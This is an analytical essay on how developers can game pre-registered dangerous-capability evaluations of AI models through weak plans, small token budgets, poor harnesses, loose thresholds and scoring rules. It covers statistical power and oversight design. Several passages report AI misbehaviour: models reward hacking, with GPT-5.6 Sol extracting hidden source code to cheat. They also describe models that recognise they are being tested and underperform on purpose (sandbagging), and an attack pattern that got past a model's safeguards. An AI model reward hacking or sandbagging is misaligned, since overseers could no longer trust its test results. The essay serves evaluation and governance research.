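# Remaining developer discretion and gaming under pre-committed AI evaluations

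## What a pre-committed evaluation fixes and what it leaves open

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause severe harm. The usual subjects are chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and AI systems that act on their own outside human control. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests before they release a new model, and sometimes during its training. Government bodies and private testing organisations run some too. Testers can't let a model carry out a real attack, so they use safer stand-ins, such as virology exam questions or a practice computer network to break into. The developer should add safeguards or hold the model back if it scores high, and can go ahead with the release if it scores low.

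*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that the procedure implicitly assumes that if testers cannot get a model to do well on the stand-in tasks, the model probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to release. But a model can also score low because the testers picked the wrong tasks or did not try very hard. An outsider who sees only the score cannot tell which explanation is correct.

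Developers mostly decide how hard to test their own models. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, reports that developers select the assessment method for each model themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) criticized this freedom, noting that evaluations were voluntary and that the policy proposals of the time let companies choose which ones to run. Some of this freedom is reasonable, because testing methods change quickly and a test that suits one model may be far too easy for the next. But it also means that the party with the most money at stake in the result decides how to produce it.

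A pre-committed evaluation regime takes away some of that freedom through rules that fix the tests, scoring and testing points before anyone knows the results. The developer files a registered plan, a time-stamped description of the evaluation that readers can later compare with the final report. Some proposals add an assessor, a person or body outside the developer that runs, chooses or checks the tests.

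The assessor may also choose which version of the model to test, so that the developer cannot simply offer the one it prefers. Developers save versions, called checkpoints, during the weeks or months of training, and one that the assessor picks for testing is called an assessor-selected checkpoint.

### Seven choices behind one score

In an invented example, a developer tests a new model's hacking ability on 20 tasks. Each task is a small computer system with a piece of text hidden inside it, and the model succeeds if it finds the text. (In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports using this format extensively.) If the model solves at least half of the tasks, the developer must add safeguards before release. With the best possible prompts, tools and budget, this model would solve such tasks 60% of the time, so it should solve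 about 12 of the 20, and the developer should have to add the safeguards.

Even a careful, honest test can clear this model by chance. If each task is an independent try with a 0.6 chance of success, the model will succeed nine times or fewer, and so be cleared, in about 13% of tests. Any evaluation involves at least seven choices, and each can change that figure substantially.

1. The threat comes first. Somebody has to decide which harm to test for, and by what route it might come about. The AI Security Institute found that performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area does not clear a model in the others.

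2. Next comes the capability threshold, the stated level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards, reporting or a pause. Developers write their own. OpenAI's "High capability" label, as quoted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), covers models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Turning those words into "half of 20 tasks" takes a good deal of judgement.

3. The tasks have to stand in for the real danger. For Barnett and Thiergart, a stand-in supports a claim of safety only if a model that fails it would also have to fail at the dangerous task itself. If there is another way to do the damage, a low score shows little.

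4. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the best performance a model can give, through prompts, tools, budget or further training. Much of it happens in the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and retries during a test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite earlier work in which single techniques of this sort lifted a model's scores enough to rival significantly larger models.

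5. The testers need a checkpoint, and they need to know what safety training it has had. The AI Security Institute asks developers for a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A refusal leaves the testers ignorant of whether the model could have done the task.

6. Scoring covers what counts as a success and how to add the successes up. One attempt at each task measures something different from the best of ten attempts.

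7. Last is the response: what the developer does when the score reaches the threshold, and how soon.

An ordinary decision about answer format can mask a gain in a worrying skill. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked at how OpenAI reported a virology test for its model o3. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer from several, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format, where the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation of the harder format only after OpenAI's report had come out, so the case is not evidence that OpenAI meant to hide anything.

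Whether a developer gains from a high or a low score depends on the kind of test. In a capability test, the developer may gain from a low score because it means fewer safeguards and an earlier release. In a safety test, such as one that counts how often a model refuses harmful requests, the developer gains from a high score. Half-hearted testing helps the developer in both cases, because a weak attempt to draw out hacking skill produces a low capability score and a weak attack on the model's safeguards produces a high safety score.

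### Writing the plan down first

Pre-registration comes from fields such as medicine and psychology, where researchers had too often tried several analyses and published the one that gave the result they wanted. A researcher who pre-registers records the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis in a time-stamped repository before collecting data. Readers can then distinguish the results of the planned analysis from those found along the way.

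The most detailed version for AI comes from Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval* (2026), a protocol that divides an evaluation into six phases:

| Phase | What the evaluators do | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose, the technical targets and the resources | |
| 2. Evaluation design | Choose the methods and specify the analysis | |
| 3. Project plan | Write the plan and circulate it for comment | Step 3.2: lodge the plan in a time-stamped repository |
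| 4. Data collection | Run pilots, then the full test | |
| 5. Data analysis | Carry out the planned analysis and check it | |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions and review the process | Step 6.4: lodge the final report and explain every deviation |

Carro and colleagues want readers to be able to see whether evaluators reported selectively or changed the analysis after seeing the results. They still let evaluators return to an earlier phase at any point, and they consider deviations from the plan "completely acceptable" if the evaluators can explain them clearly. This flexibility is sensible for a young science because evaluators need to be able to correct mistakes in their plans. It also lets a developer register one harness, use another, and stay within the protocol by giving a reason.

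Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to share a registration with a trusted third party, a review board or the general public, depending on what it contains. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a full plan for a bioweapons test could help an attacker, and a public list of tasks could end up in a model's training data. But if the plan is private, outsiders depend on whoever holds it to compare it with the finished evaluation and report any mismatch. Carro and colleagues also think public registration discourages evaluators from running the study first and registering it afterwards, since outside comments might force changes to a plan they had already carried out.

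Pre-registration developed in science as a defence against false positives. A psychologist usually wants to find an effect, and a plan lodged in advance makes it harder to search the data for one. A developer running a capability test may instead hope to find nothing, and can achieve that with a weak test that was fully specified and registered months ahead. Carro and colleagues worry mainly about developers who make a system look better than it is, for example by publishing only the benchmarks on which it does well, and their protocol fits that problem closely. It does less about an evaluation that was poorly designed from the start, although critics can object during the comment stage before registration.

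The authors wrote the protocol with small and medium-sized teams in mind, and doubt that it can cover everything a large laboratory does for a frontier model. They also consider it a poor fit for evaluations on very short timelines, and much pre-release testing is done on such timelines.

### Who has taken it up

Many professional model evaluators now recommend pre-registration. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, describes it in the glossary as best practice for AI evaluations. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, not developers. Carro and colleagues report that RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) recommends pre-registration as a gold standard for general-purpose AI.

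The AI Security Institute uses pre-commitment as well as recommending it. Its staff write, review and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start setting up the model. Doing this slow work in advance deals with the problem of short timelines. The institute's plans cover the background, the tasks, the scoring, the expected form of the results and the rules for elicitation. They leave out the final prompts, settings and tool set-up, because staff have to tune those to the model once they have access to it.

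That omission is reasonable for a government tester with nothing to sell, but if a developer used the same template, one of the most important choices would remain open. The institute's stated reasons for preregistering are mostly internal: clarity within the team, less work during testing and enough time for quality checks. They do not include letting the public compare the plan with the report.

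Developers made little use of pre-commitment when researchers last compared their reports closely. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM as a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. To earn full credit on one criterion, a developer must disclose what results would have changed its conclusion and whether it had registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. This is meant to prevent "goal-post shifting". In their fictional example, a developer tells two government institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model scores above the human expert average on two or more benchmarks.

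Reed and colleagues then applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. None of the three reports gave concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions. OpenAI did have indicative thresholds for internal use, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks without saying how they would combine. Three reports from one season are a small sample, and the reviewers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. They ask only that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, which the developers could still revise.

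Academic researchers have shown that stricter commitments are workable. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its datasets, 11 test configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds on March 25, 2026, then ran the protocol on six models that companies released afterwards, so the plan could not have been fitted to the results. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) froze its plan with a cryptographic fingerprint, which would expose any later edit, and logged each subsequent change with its time. Neither team was testing for dangerous capabilities or had a product whose release depended on the outcome.

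None of this obliges a frontier developer to register anything. A developer's own commitment to outside review of its test protocols can be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one such policy 25% on this point because the company seeks outside input only "as deemed appropriate". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but a developer could try to meet that requirement without registering a plan first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closer by proposing that companies notify the government before a large training run and, in time, submit a risk assessment that includes their testing plans.

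### Where the effort goes when a rule fixes only part

Economics offers a reason to expect that, if a regulator required registration, developers would put more work into whatever the requirement left out. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study a principal who hires an agent for a job with several parts, only some of which the principal can measure. Their leading example is paying teachers based on pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing skills to drill whatever the test covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers in 1989.

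In the model the agent chooses how much effort to give each activity, $t = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$, at a private cost $C(t)$. The principal gets a benefit $B(t)$ but observes only noisy signals, $x = \mu(t) + \varepsilon$, and pays a wage of $\alpha^{T}x + \beta$. The agent therefore picks the efforts that maximise

$$\alpha^{T}\mu(t) - C(t).$$

The principal's benefit $B(t)$ does not appear in that expression. If the cost depends only on total effort, a higher reward for one activity draws effort away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the rewards should be for the parts that compete with it, and that a flat wage is sometimes best.

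The model also allows for signals that respond to activities the principal never wanted. The paper's example is the manipulation of accounting figures, and a tilted evaluation is similar. Here the regulator is the principal, the developer is the agent, and the test result is the signal. To use invented numbers for the 20-task case, suppose a month of real safety work, such as removing the hacking skill from the AI model, lowers the expected score by one task. A month spent picking convenient tasks lowers it by two, and a month spent finding a weak but defensible harness lowers it by three. A developer that cares only about getting a low score would spend every month on the harness.

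If the regulator then fixes the harness, the developer moves on to picking tasks. It turns to safety work only when no other method lowers the score by more than one task a month. So how well a rule works depends less on how many choices it fixes than on the easiest way left to lower the score. A partial rule may change how the developer tilts the score without making anything safer.

Holmstrom and Milgrom treat constraints as a substitute for rewards where performance is hard to measure, and a registered plan is one such constraint. They also find that it can be better to split a job, so that one person does the easily measured tasks and someone else does the others. Letting an assessor choose the checkpoint follows a similar logic.

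The pressure the model predicts depends on how far the two sides' interests differ. If principal and agent want the same thing, the agent needs no incentive pay. A developer may well want an accurate figure for its own purposes, since it has customers, staff and a reputation to lose. The model gives a reason to check whether developers have tilted the choices that a rule leaves open, but it is not evidence that any particular developer has done so.

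### Five openings

The developer with the 20 hacking tasks has now registered the tasks and the 50% trigger, and it follows the plan exactly. To avoid the safeguards, it needs the score to drop from about twelve to nine. The choices that the rule still leaves to the developer are its latitude, much of which has legitimate uses. Gaming means using latitude to get a favourable result without the safety that the result should show. Five kinds of latitude, called openings here, let a developer, or in one case the model itself, tilt the result without breaking the registered plan.

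- A developer can register a weak plan from the start, with a poor harness or a small budget under which the model solves nine tasks instead of twelve.
- It can define the threshold so loosely, or leave so much judgement over whether the model has crossed it, that even twelve successes do not count.
- It can train the model on material close to the 20 registered tasks, so that the score on them no longer matches the score on held-out tasks, which are tasks of the same kind that the developer has not seen.
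- The model can recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then underperform strategically, which they call sandbagging, without any instruction from the developer.
- The developer can time its tests and releases so that the checkpoint that solved nine tasks is not the one that the public, or its own staff, end up using.

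## Registering a weak plan

A developer can lower a score most easily before it registers the plan. The developer with the 20 hacking tasks has to write down how many tasks it will use and how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) the model may use on each. It also has to name the harness and the result that will trigger the safeguards. Every entry can be specific, dated and honest even if the test has little chance of finding the danger. Comparing the report with the plan later won't reveal this weakness, because the two will match.

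Tasks that are too hard, or impossible because a file is missing, keep a capability score low. Weak attacks similarly make a safety test easier to pass. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards. AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that worked across all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, then built a custom harness that kept reapplying it through long conversations. A plan that allowed only simple prompts could have made the safeguards look much stronger.

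Developers can also register weak studies with human participants. A human uplift study compares people with access to an AI model to people without it. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run such studies. One thought that complete novices would show little uplift because they don't know how to use the tool. Another warned that finding no uplift on one route to causing harm does not rule out uplift on other routes. A developer could therefore register a study of novices on a single route and have a fair chance of finding no uplift. It might also have good reasons for that design, since specialists are expensive to recruit and researchers have to narrow the scenario to make it possible to study.

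### Twenty tasks and the burden of proof

So far the developer has had to add safeguards if the model solves ten of the 20 tasks. A statistician might object that ten successes could be luck, and suggest requiring safeguards only if the score is *significantly* above 50%. The usual check is a one-sided 5% test, which counts a score as significant only if a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would score that high at most 5% of the time.

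With 20 independent tasks, a 50% model gets 14 or more right about 5.8% of the time, which is slightly too often, and 15 or more about 2.1% of the time. So the safeguards now need 15 successes. The model in the example really solves 60% of such tasks, and its chance of reaching 15 is

$$P(X \ge 15) = \sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{20-k} \approx 0.13.$$

The test's statistical power, or its probability of detecting a real effect, is 13%. The developer therefore avoids the safeguards about seven times in eight, even though the rule is a standard one. With 200 tasks, the threshold is 113 successes, and the same model reaches it about 86% of the time.

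The 5% limit protects the developer against a false alarm, but the rule doesn't limit the chance of missing a dangerous model, which depends on how many tasks the developer chose to register. Reversing the burden of proof changes this by requiring the developer to add safeguards *unless* the score is significantly below 50%. With 20 tasks, the developer could then avoid the safeguards only if the model succeeded on five or fewer. A model with a 60% success rate does that badly about once in 600 tests, so even 20 tasks would almost always trigger the safeguards.

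The table gives the chance that the developer has to add safeguards under each rule. The middle column of results is for the same 60% model in a poor harness that lets it solve only 45% of tasks. The last column is for a model that really is below the threshold because it can solve only 40% of tasks.

| Safeguards follow if the score is | Tasks | 60% model, tested well | 60% model, poor harness | 40% model, tested well |
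|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 50% | 20 | 87% | 41% | 24% |
| at least 50% | 200 | over 99% | 9% | under 1% |
| significantly above 50% | 20 | 13% | under 1% | under 1% |
| significantly above 50% | 200 | 86% | under 1% | under 1% |
| not significantly below 50% | 20 | over 99% | 94% | 87% |
| not significantly below 50% | 200 | over 99% | 64% | 14% |

The last column shows the drawback of the reversed burden. With 20 tasks, a developer whose model is below the threshold has to add safeguards 87% of the time, but it can reduce that to 14% by writing 180 more tasks. Under the significance rule, a developer that wants to avoid safeguards should register as few tasks as it is allowed to, while under the reversed rule, a developer with a safe model should register as many as it can. I think this change in incentives matters more than the exact percentages.

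In the poor-harness column, going from 20 tasks to 200 under the simple rule makes the safeguards less likely, because the larger test measures the wrong success rate more precisely. Reversing the burden helps, but if the harness were bad enough to hold the model to a 20% success rate, the developer would still pass a 20-task test about 80% of the time.

These figures also assume that every attempt is independent, but repeated attempts at the same task often give the same result. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, gives an example in its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the same 20 tasks ten times each is therefore a poor substitute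 for running 200 different tasks.

Few test suites are that large. One set of AISI's hacking tasks has 71, and with that many, the significance rule would detect the 60% model only about half the time. The uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and some had fewer than 20. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to work out in advance, where possible, how many items they need. As a rule of thumb, it also suggests using 70 to 80% of the items to tune prompts and settings and keeping the rest for the final score. A developer with only 20 tasks would then have four to six for the final score. With five, a model would have to solve every one to score significantly above 50%, and a 60% model would do that about 8% of the time.

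### Token budgets and harnesses

A reader can count the tasks in a plan but will find it harder to tell whether a budget of, say, 2.5 million tokens per task is generous or too small.

AISI and the security company Irregular reran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger token budgets than usual. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a capability threshold. The sample was large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

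AISI found the same pattern in larger exercises on cyber ranges, which are practice networks where a model has to chain together many steps of an attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI cites this result in its playbook and concludes that evaluators should describe such a score as performance under one harness and budget, not as the limit of what the model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that no model it tested finished one of these ranges with fewer than 30 million tokens. The task takes a human expert roughly 20 hours.

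A small token budget lowers performance most on long tasks, because they need the most tokens. It therefore lowers a model's estimated time horizon, a popular measure of ability defined as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes with a given reliability. On AISI's narrower hacking tasks, the strongest models' estimated horizon at 80% reliability rose from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. A developer with a threshold of one working day would have found these models well below it with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one. AISI had used 2.5 million tokens for its earlier estimates, so a developer that registered the same budget could have cited a respectable precedent.

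Bigger budgets do not help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks outside hacking, and compared a typical published budget with a much larger one:

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
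| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Results varied widely between models in the first two averages, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks. Gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because typical budgets were already large. A regulator therefore could not sensibly set one token budget for every subject, and a developer with a medical benchmark might be right that more tokens would be wasted. McFadyen and colleagues also found that letting a model submit repeated answers raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points, so a plan with a huge token budget can still be weak if it allows only one submission.

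The harness matters in much the same way. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges with compaction, a technique that summarises the earlier part of a long run so that the model keeps track of what it has done. Testers who left it out would have underestimated the model. They might still have had a good reason to use a plain, standard harness, since it makes comparisons between models fair. But it becomes a problem if a developer registers such a harness and then uses the score to argue that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. OpenAI recommends the strongest credible setup for that kind of claim.

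Cost is not a strong excuse for a weak plan, at least for short hacking tasks. With its 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. At that rate, running 200 tasks five times each would cost about $10,000. Writing 200 good tasks would probably cost a developer far more.

### What counts as a success

Developers also have to decide in advance how to score reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a flaw in the task or the scoring without doing the work. METR's measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at first gave a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes were reward hacks, and without them the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR added the model to its public record on April 10, 2026, and OpenAI gives both figures in its playbook.

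A later model made the problem much worse. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same basic harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR got three estimates of the task length at which the model succeeds half the time:

- about 11 hours if a cheating attempt counts as a failure, which is METR's usual rule (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours)
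- about 71 hours if METR discards those attempts (13 to 11,400 hours)
- over 270 hours if they count as successes.

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

One line in the scoring rules of a pre-committed test can therefore change the result by a factor of more than 20. METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring honest software work, but it is less obviously right for hacking, where a model that breaks into the grading system has arguably just demonstrated the skill being tested. A developer that registers this rule for a hacking test would be following ordinary practice and would also get the lowest available score.

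### Vague plans and quiet deviations in other sciences

Medicine and psychology have used registered plans long enough for researchers to have checked how well they worked, and the results are fairly bad.

In *COMPare* (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, comparing the published outcomes with the ones the researchers had specified beforehand. On average, the trial reports correctly gave 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five undeclared new outcomes per trial. Goldacre's team judged that 58 trials needed a correction letter, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

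Psychologists did no better at first. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined 27 studies that *Psychological Science* had published with a preregistration badge. Two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none. The deviations mostly concerned sample sizes, rules for excluding data, and the statistical analysis.

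Van den Akker and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, compared 459 preregistrations with the published articles. About half of the studies dropped a registered hypothesis, and slightly more than half added a new one. The team did not find enough evidence to say that the added hypotheses were more likely to be statistically significant. For anyone checking AI evaluations, this is a warning that undisclosed changes can be common even when nobody can show that they made the results look better.

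Vague plans make deviations hard to recognise. In *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (2020), Bakker and colleagues compared two registration formats, with just over 50 plans in each. One format asked researchers detailed questions and had an outsider check that the plan was complete, while the other left them mostly free to write what they liked. The detailed format ruled out more of the researchers' later choices, but neither format ruled out all of them. Even trained readers agreed on the number of hypotheses in a plan only 14% of the time. If an AI developer registers "an appropriate harness" and "a sufficient budget", almost any harness and budget it later uses will fit the plan.

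These fields use registered plans mainly to guard against false positives, so the counts provide considerable evidence about whether people follow those plans, but very little about whether people with a stake in a null result register weak tests.

### What a plan can enforce

Economic theory helps to explain the difference. In *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, first circulated in 2022, the economists Maximilian Kasy and Jann Spiess model a drug company that analyses trial data and a regulator that decides whether to approve the drug. The company chooses which statistics to report, and the regulator cannot tell whether it has left out unfavourable ones. If the two sides want different things, the regulator cannot apply many sensible decision rules. It can apply more of them if the company submits a plan before seeing the data, because it then knows what to expect. Kasy and Spiess show that the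 best policy is to have the company register a valid statistical test and to assume the worst about any registered statistic that it fails to report.

In the hacking test, assuming the worst means counting missing results as successes. Suppose the developer registers 20 tasks, then reports that five had technical faults and that the model solved six of the other 15. The reported success rate would be 40%, well below the threshold. A regulator following Kasy and Spiess would instead count 11 successes out of 20, or 55%, which would trigger the safeguards. This would give developers a reason to prevent technical faults.

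How well the theory applies to AI testing depends on the burden of proof. A drug company wants to *reject* the starting assumption that its drug does not work, and a valid test limits how often it can do so wrongly. An AI developer is in the same position if the starting assumption is that its model is dangerous, and the theory then carries over well. But if the starting assumption is that the model is safe, the developer benefits from a valid test with very little power, because such a test would rarely reject that assumption even if the model were dangerous.

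The model also leaves out effort. The company in it can hide data but cannot make the data less informative by trying less hard. A developer testing an AI system can do this by using a poor harness, and reporting every result would still fully satisfy the model's regulator.

### Strengthening the plan before it is locked

Following a weak plan doesn't fix it, so somebody has to object while the plan can still change. Some scientific journals already allow for this with registered reports, in which reviewers examine the methods before the researchers collect any data, and the journal agrees in advance to publish the results whatever they are. *An excess of positive results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers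 may save their riskier ideas for registered reports, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

A reviewer of the hacking plan could ask why there are only 20 tasks, why the budget is so small, and whether the burden of proof should be reversed. These questions are easier to raise before testing than afterwards. But plan review for AI would lack the journal's promise to publish a registered report whatever the result, which removes most of the reward for getting one result over another. An AI developer whose plan an assessor has approved can still release its model earlier if the score is low, so it has a strong incentive to argue for the weakest plan the assessor will accept.

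An assessor is in a stronger position if some requirements are not negotiable. One could be a minimum number of tasks or, better, a minimum statistical power, such as an 80% chance of triggering safeguards for a model ten points above the threshold. The 200-task test meets that standard under the significance rule, while the 20-task test falls far short. A power requirement also lets developers choose how to meet it.

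Effort needs a floor of its own. METR's 2024 guidelines for elicitation are the most detailed attempt at one. METR asks testers to give the model at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, access to a command line, room to reason, and a way of managing long tasks. The testers improve the setup on one set of tasks and then score the model on another. They sort what still goes wrong into three groups:

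- *Spurious* failures have an easy general fix, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or a refusal that a little training would remove. Testers must correct these or count the run as a success.
- *Real* failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical point. Testers try to reduce these beforehand but let them stand in the final score.
- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out. Testers can treat these as spurious or try to fix them beforehand.

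An outsider can then read the failed runs and check the sorting. In the 20-task example, suppose the poor harness cuts off the instructions, and the model fails three tasks it would otherwise have passed. METR's procedure counts all three as successes, which raises the score from nine back to 12. METR also wants the testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally a second team would then try to improve it. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it wrote the guidelines, and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

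OpenAI has adopted a simpler minimum standard. It asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, so that they do not rely only on a more basic interface than users have. This rules out the worst harnesses, but it also lets a developer set the minimum standard for testing its own models. A regulator would probably want someone else to confirm that the standard is high enough.

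Barnett and Thiergart want developers to defend their whole argument as well as the score. Developers would publish the assumptions behind an evaluation, justify each one and submit the justifications to outside experts. If the experts find the justifications inadequate, development should not continue. Under this rule, the developer with the small budget would have to explain why an attacker could not spend more.

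Reviewers should be able to ask this question, and Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to answer it for misuse by people, because testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. For an AI system acting on its own, testers would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart say it is currently unclear how anyone could justify claiming to have done that. Their rule, if applied strictly, would therefore halt much of frontier development now. They might accept that conclusion. A regulator that did not would have to decide how much justification was enough, which would bring back some of the discretion the rule was meant to remove.

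### When the plan goes stale

Developers can reasonably object that models change faster than plans. A token budget that was generous for last year's model can be too small for this year's. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, partly because they can solve harder tasks with them. AISI estimated that the upward trend in leading models' abilities on its hacking tasks was about 60% steeper when measured with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A plan fixed in every detail might therefore get weaker with each new model. Similarly, METR's tasks are no longer long or hard enough to give reliable time horizons above 16 hours.

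One answer is to register a procedure in place of a number. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether extra tokens still bring harder tasks within a model's reach. McFadyen and colleagues use a formula that could serve as a stopping rule, although they meant it only as a description. If $y$ is the score at a given budget, the growth remaining at the largest budget tested is

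$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth below one point weak. A model that scores 45% with 25 million tokens and 48% with 50 million has a growth of about ten points, so the testers should carry on. The rule adapts to each new model, and the developer can't choose where it stops.

It has practical limits. On 20 tasks with one attempt each, a single extra success moves the score by five points, which is far too coarse for measuring growth. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues looked at on AISI's hacking tasks were still above the one-point line at 50 million tokens, so a developer would need some upper limit on spending. If the score is still climbing at that limit, the result is only a lower bound. With the burden of proof reversed, the developer could not use it to show that the model is below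 the threshold.

Plans also need unforeseen repairs, and protocols such as PREP-Eval rightly allow them. A regulator could treat repairs differently depending on whether they raise or lower the score. Changes that can only improve the model's performance, such as a fixed bug or a larger budget, could go ahead with a note in the log. Changes that might lower a capability score would need the assessor's agreement before anyone saw the results. METR already applies a similar idea to repeated runs. If the score drops significantly after testers exclude or redo some of them, METR treats this as evidence of gaming. The log would also help outsiders judge changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened their safety commitments over time, and that outsiders could not easily tell this from sensible adaptation without a record of the changes and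 the reasons for them.

Because of this asymmetry, scores will tend to be too high, and some safe models will get safeguards they did not need. Developers could reasonably ask for a quick appeal or the chance to run a larger test.

Human uplift studies are the hardest case. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described a model that began refusing far more requests after an update, while the team was still preparing its experiment. The team no longer had access to the earlier version. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version for the length of a study. But testing the next model means recruiting new participants, who will have become better at using AI in the meantime. By the time a careful uplift study is finished, the public may be using a different model.

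## Defining the threshold and declaring it crossed

The developer with the 20 hacking tasks has now tested its model properly, and the model has solved 12. The registered plan calls for safeguards at ten. That figure is a proxy for a sentence in the developer's safety policy, perhaps one about models that "substantially help attackers". In the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published, the company itself words that sentence, picks a measure for it, judges whether a given model has crossed the threshold, and revises the text when it goes out of date.

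Each of these powers can change the outcome while the tests and the score stay the same. A developer could word the threshold as "breaks into a company network without human help" and argue that solving small puzzles falls well short of that. If the model solved nine of ten easy tasks and three of ten hard ones, the developer could judge it by its 30% score on the hard tasks, which look most like real attacks, instead of its 60% score overall. It could treat ten successes as grounds for a review, and the reviewers could decide that three of the 12 successes were lucky. Or it could accept the result and raise the trigger to 13 before testing the next model.

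A careful registered plan would block some of these moves for a single test, but most real thresholds are much vaguer than a count of tasks, and developers often have good reasons to adjust them. Anthropic (2026) records an early example in the version history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that ties its safeguards to its models' abilities. During the policy's first year, the company replaced the tasks the policy named for testing autonomy without updating the policy. It believed the new tasks tested the same ability better, but admitted that the text was ambiguous and could be read as requiring an update.

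### From two levels to one

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the best example of all four powers in use. It addresses the concern that AI systems able to do such research could speed up the creation of their own successors until people can no longer check the results. In March 2025 Anthropic split its existing AI research thresholds into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which roughly means the combined improvement from better methods and more computing power.

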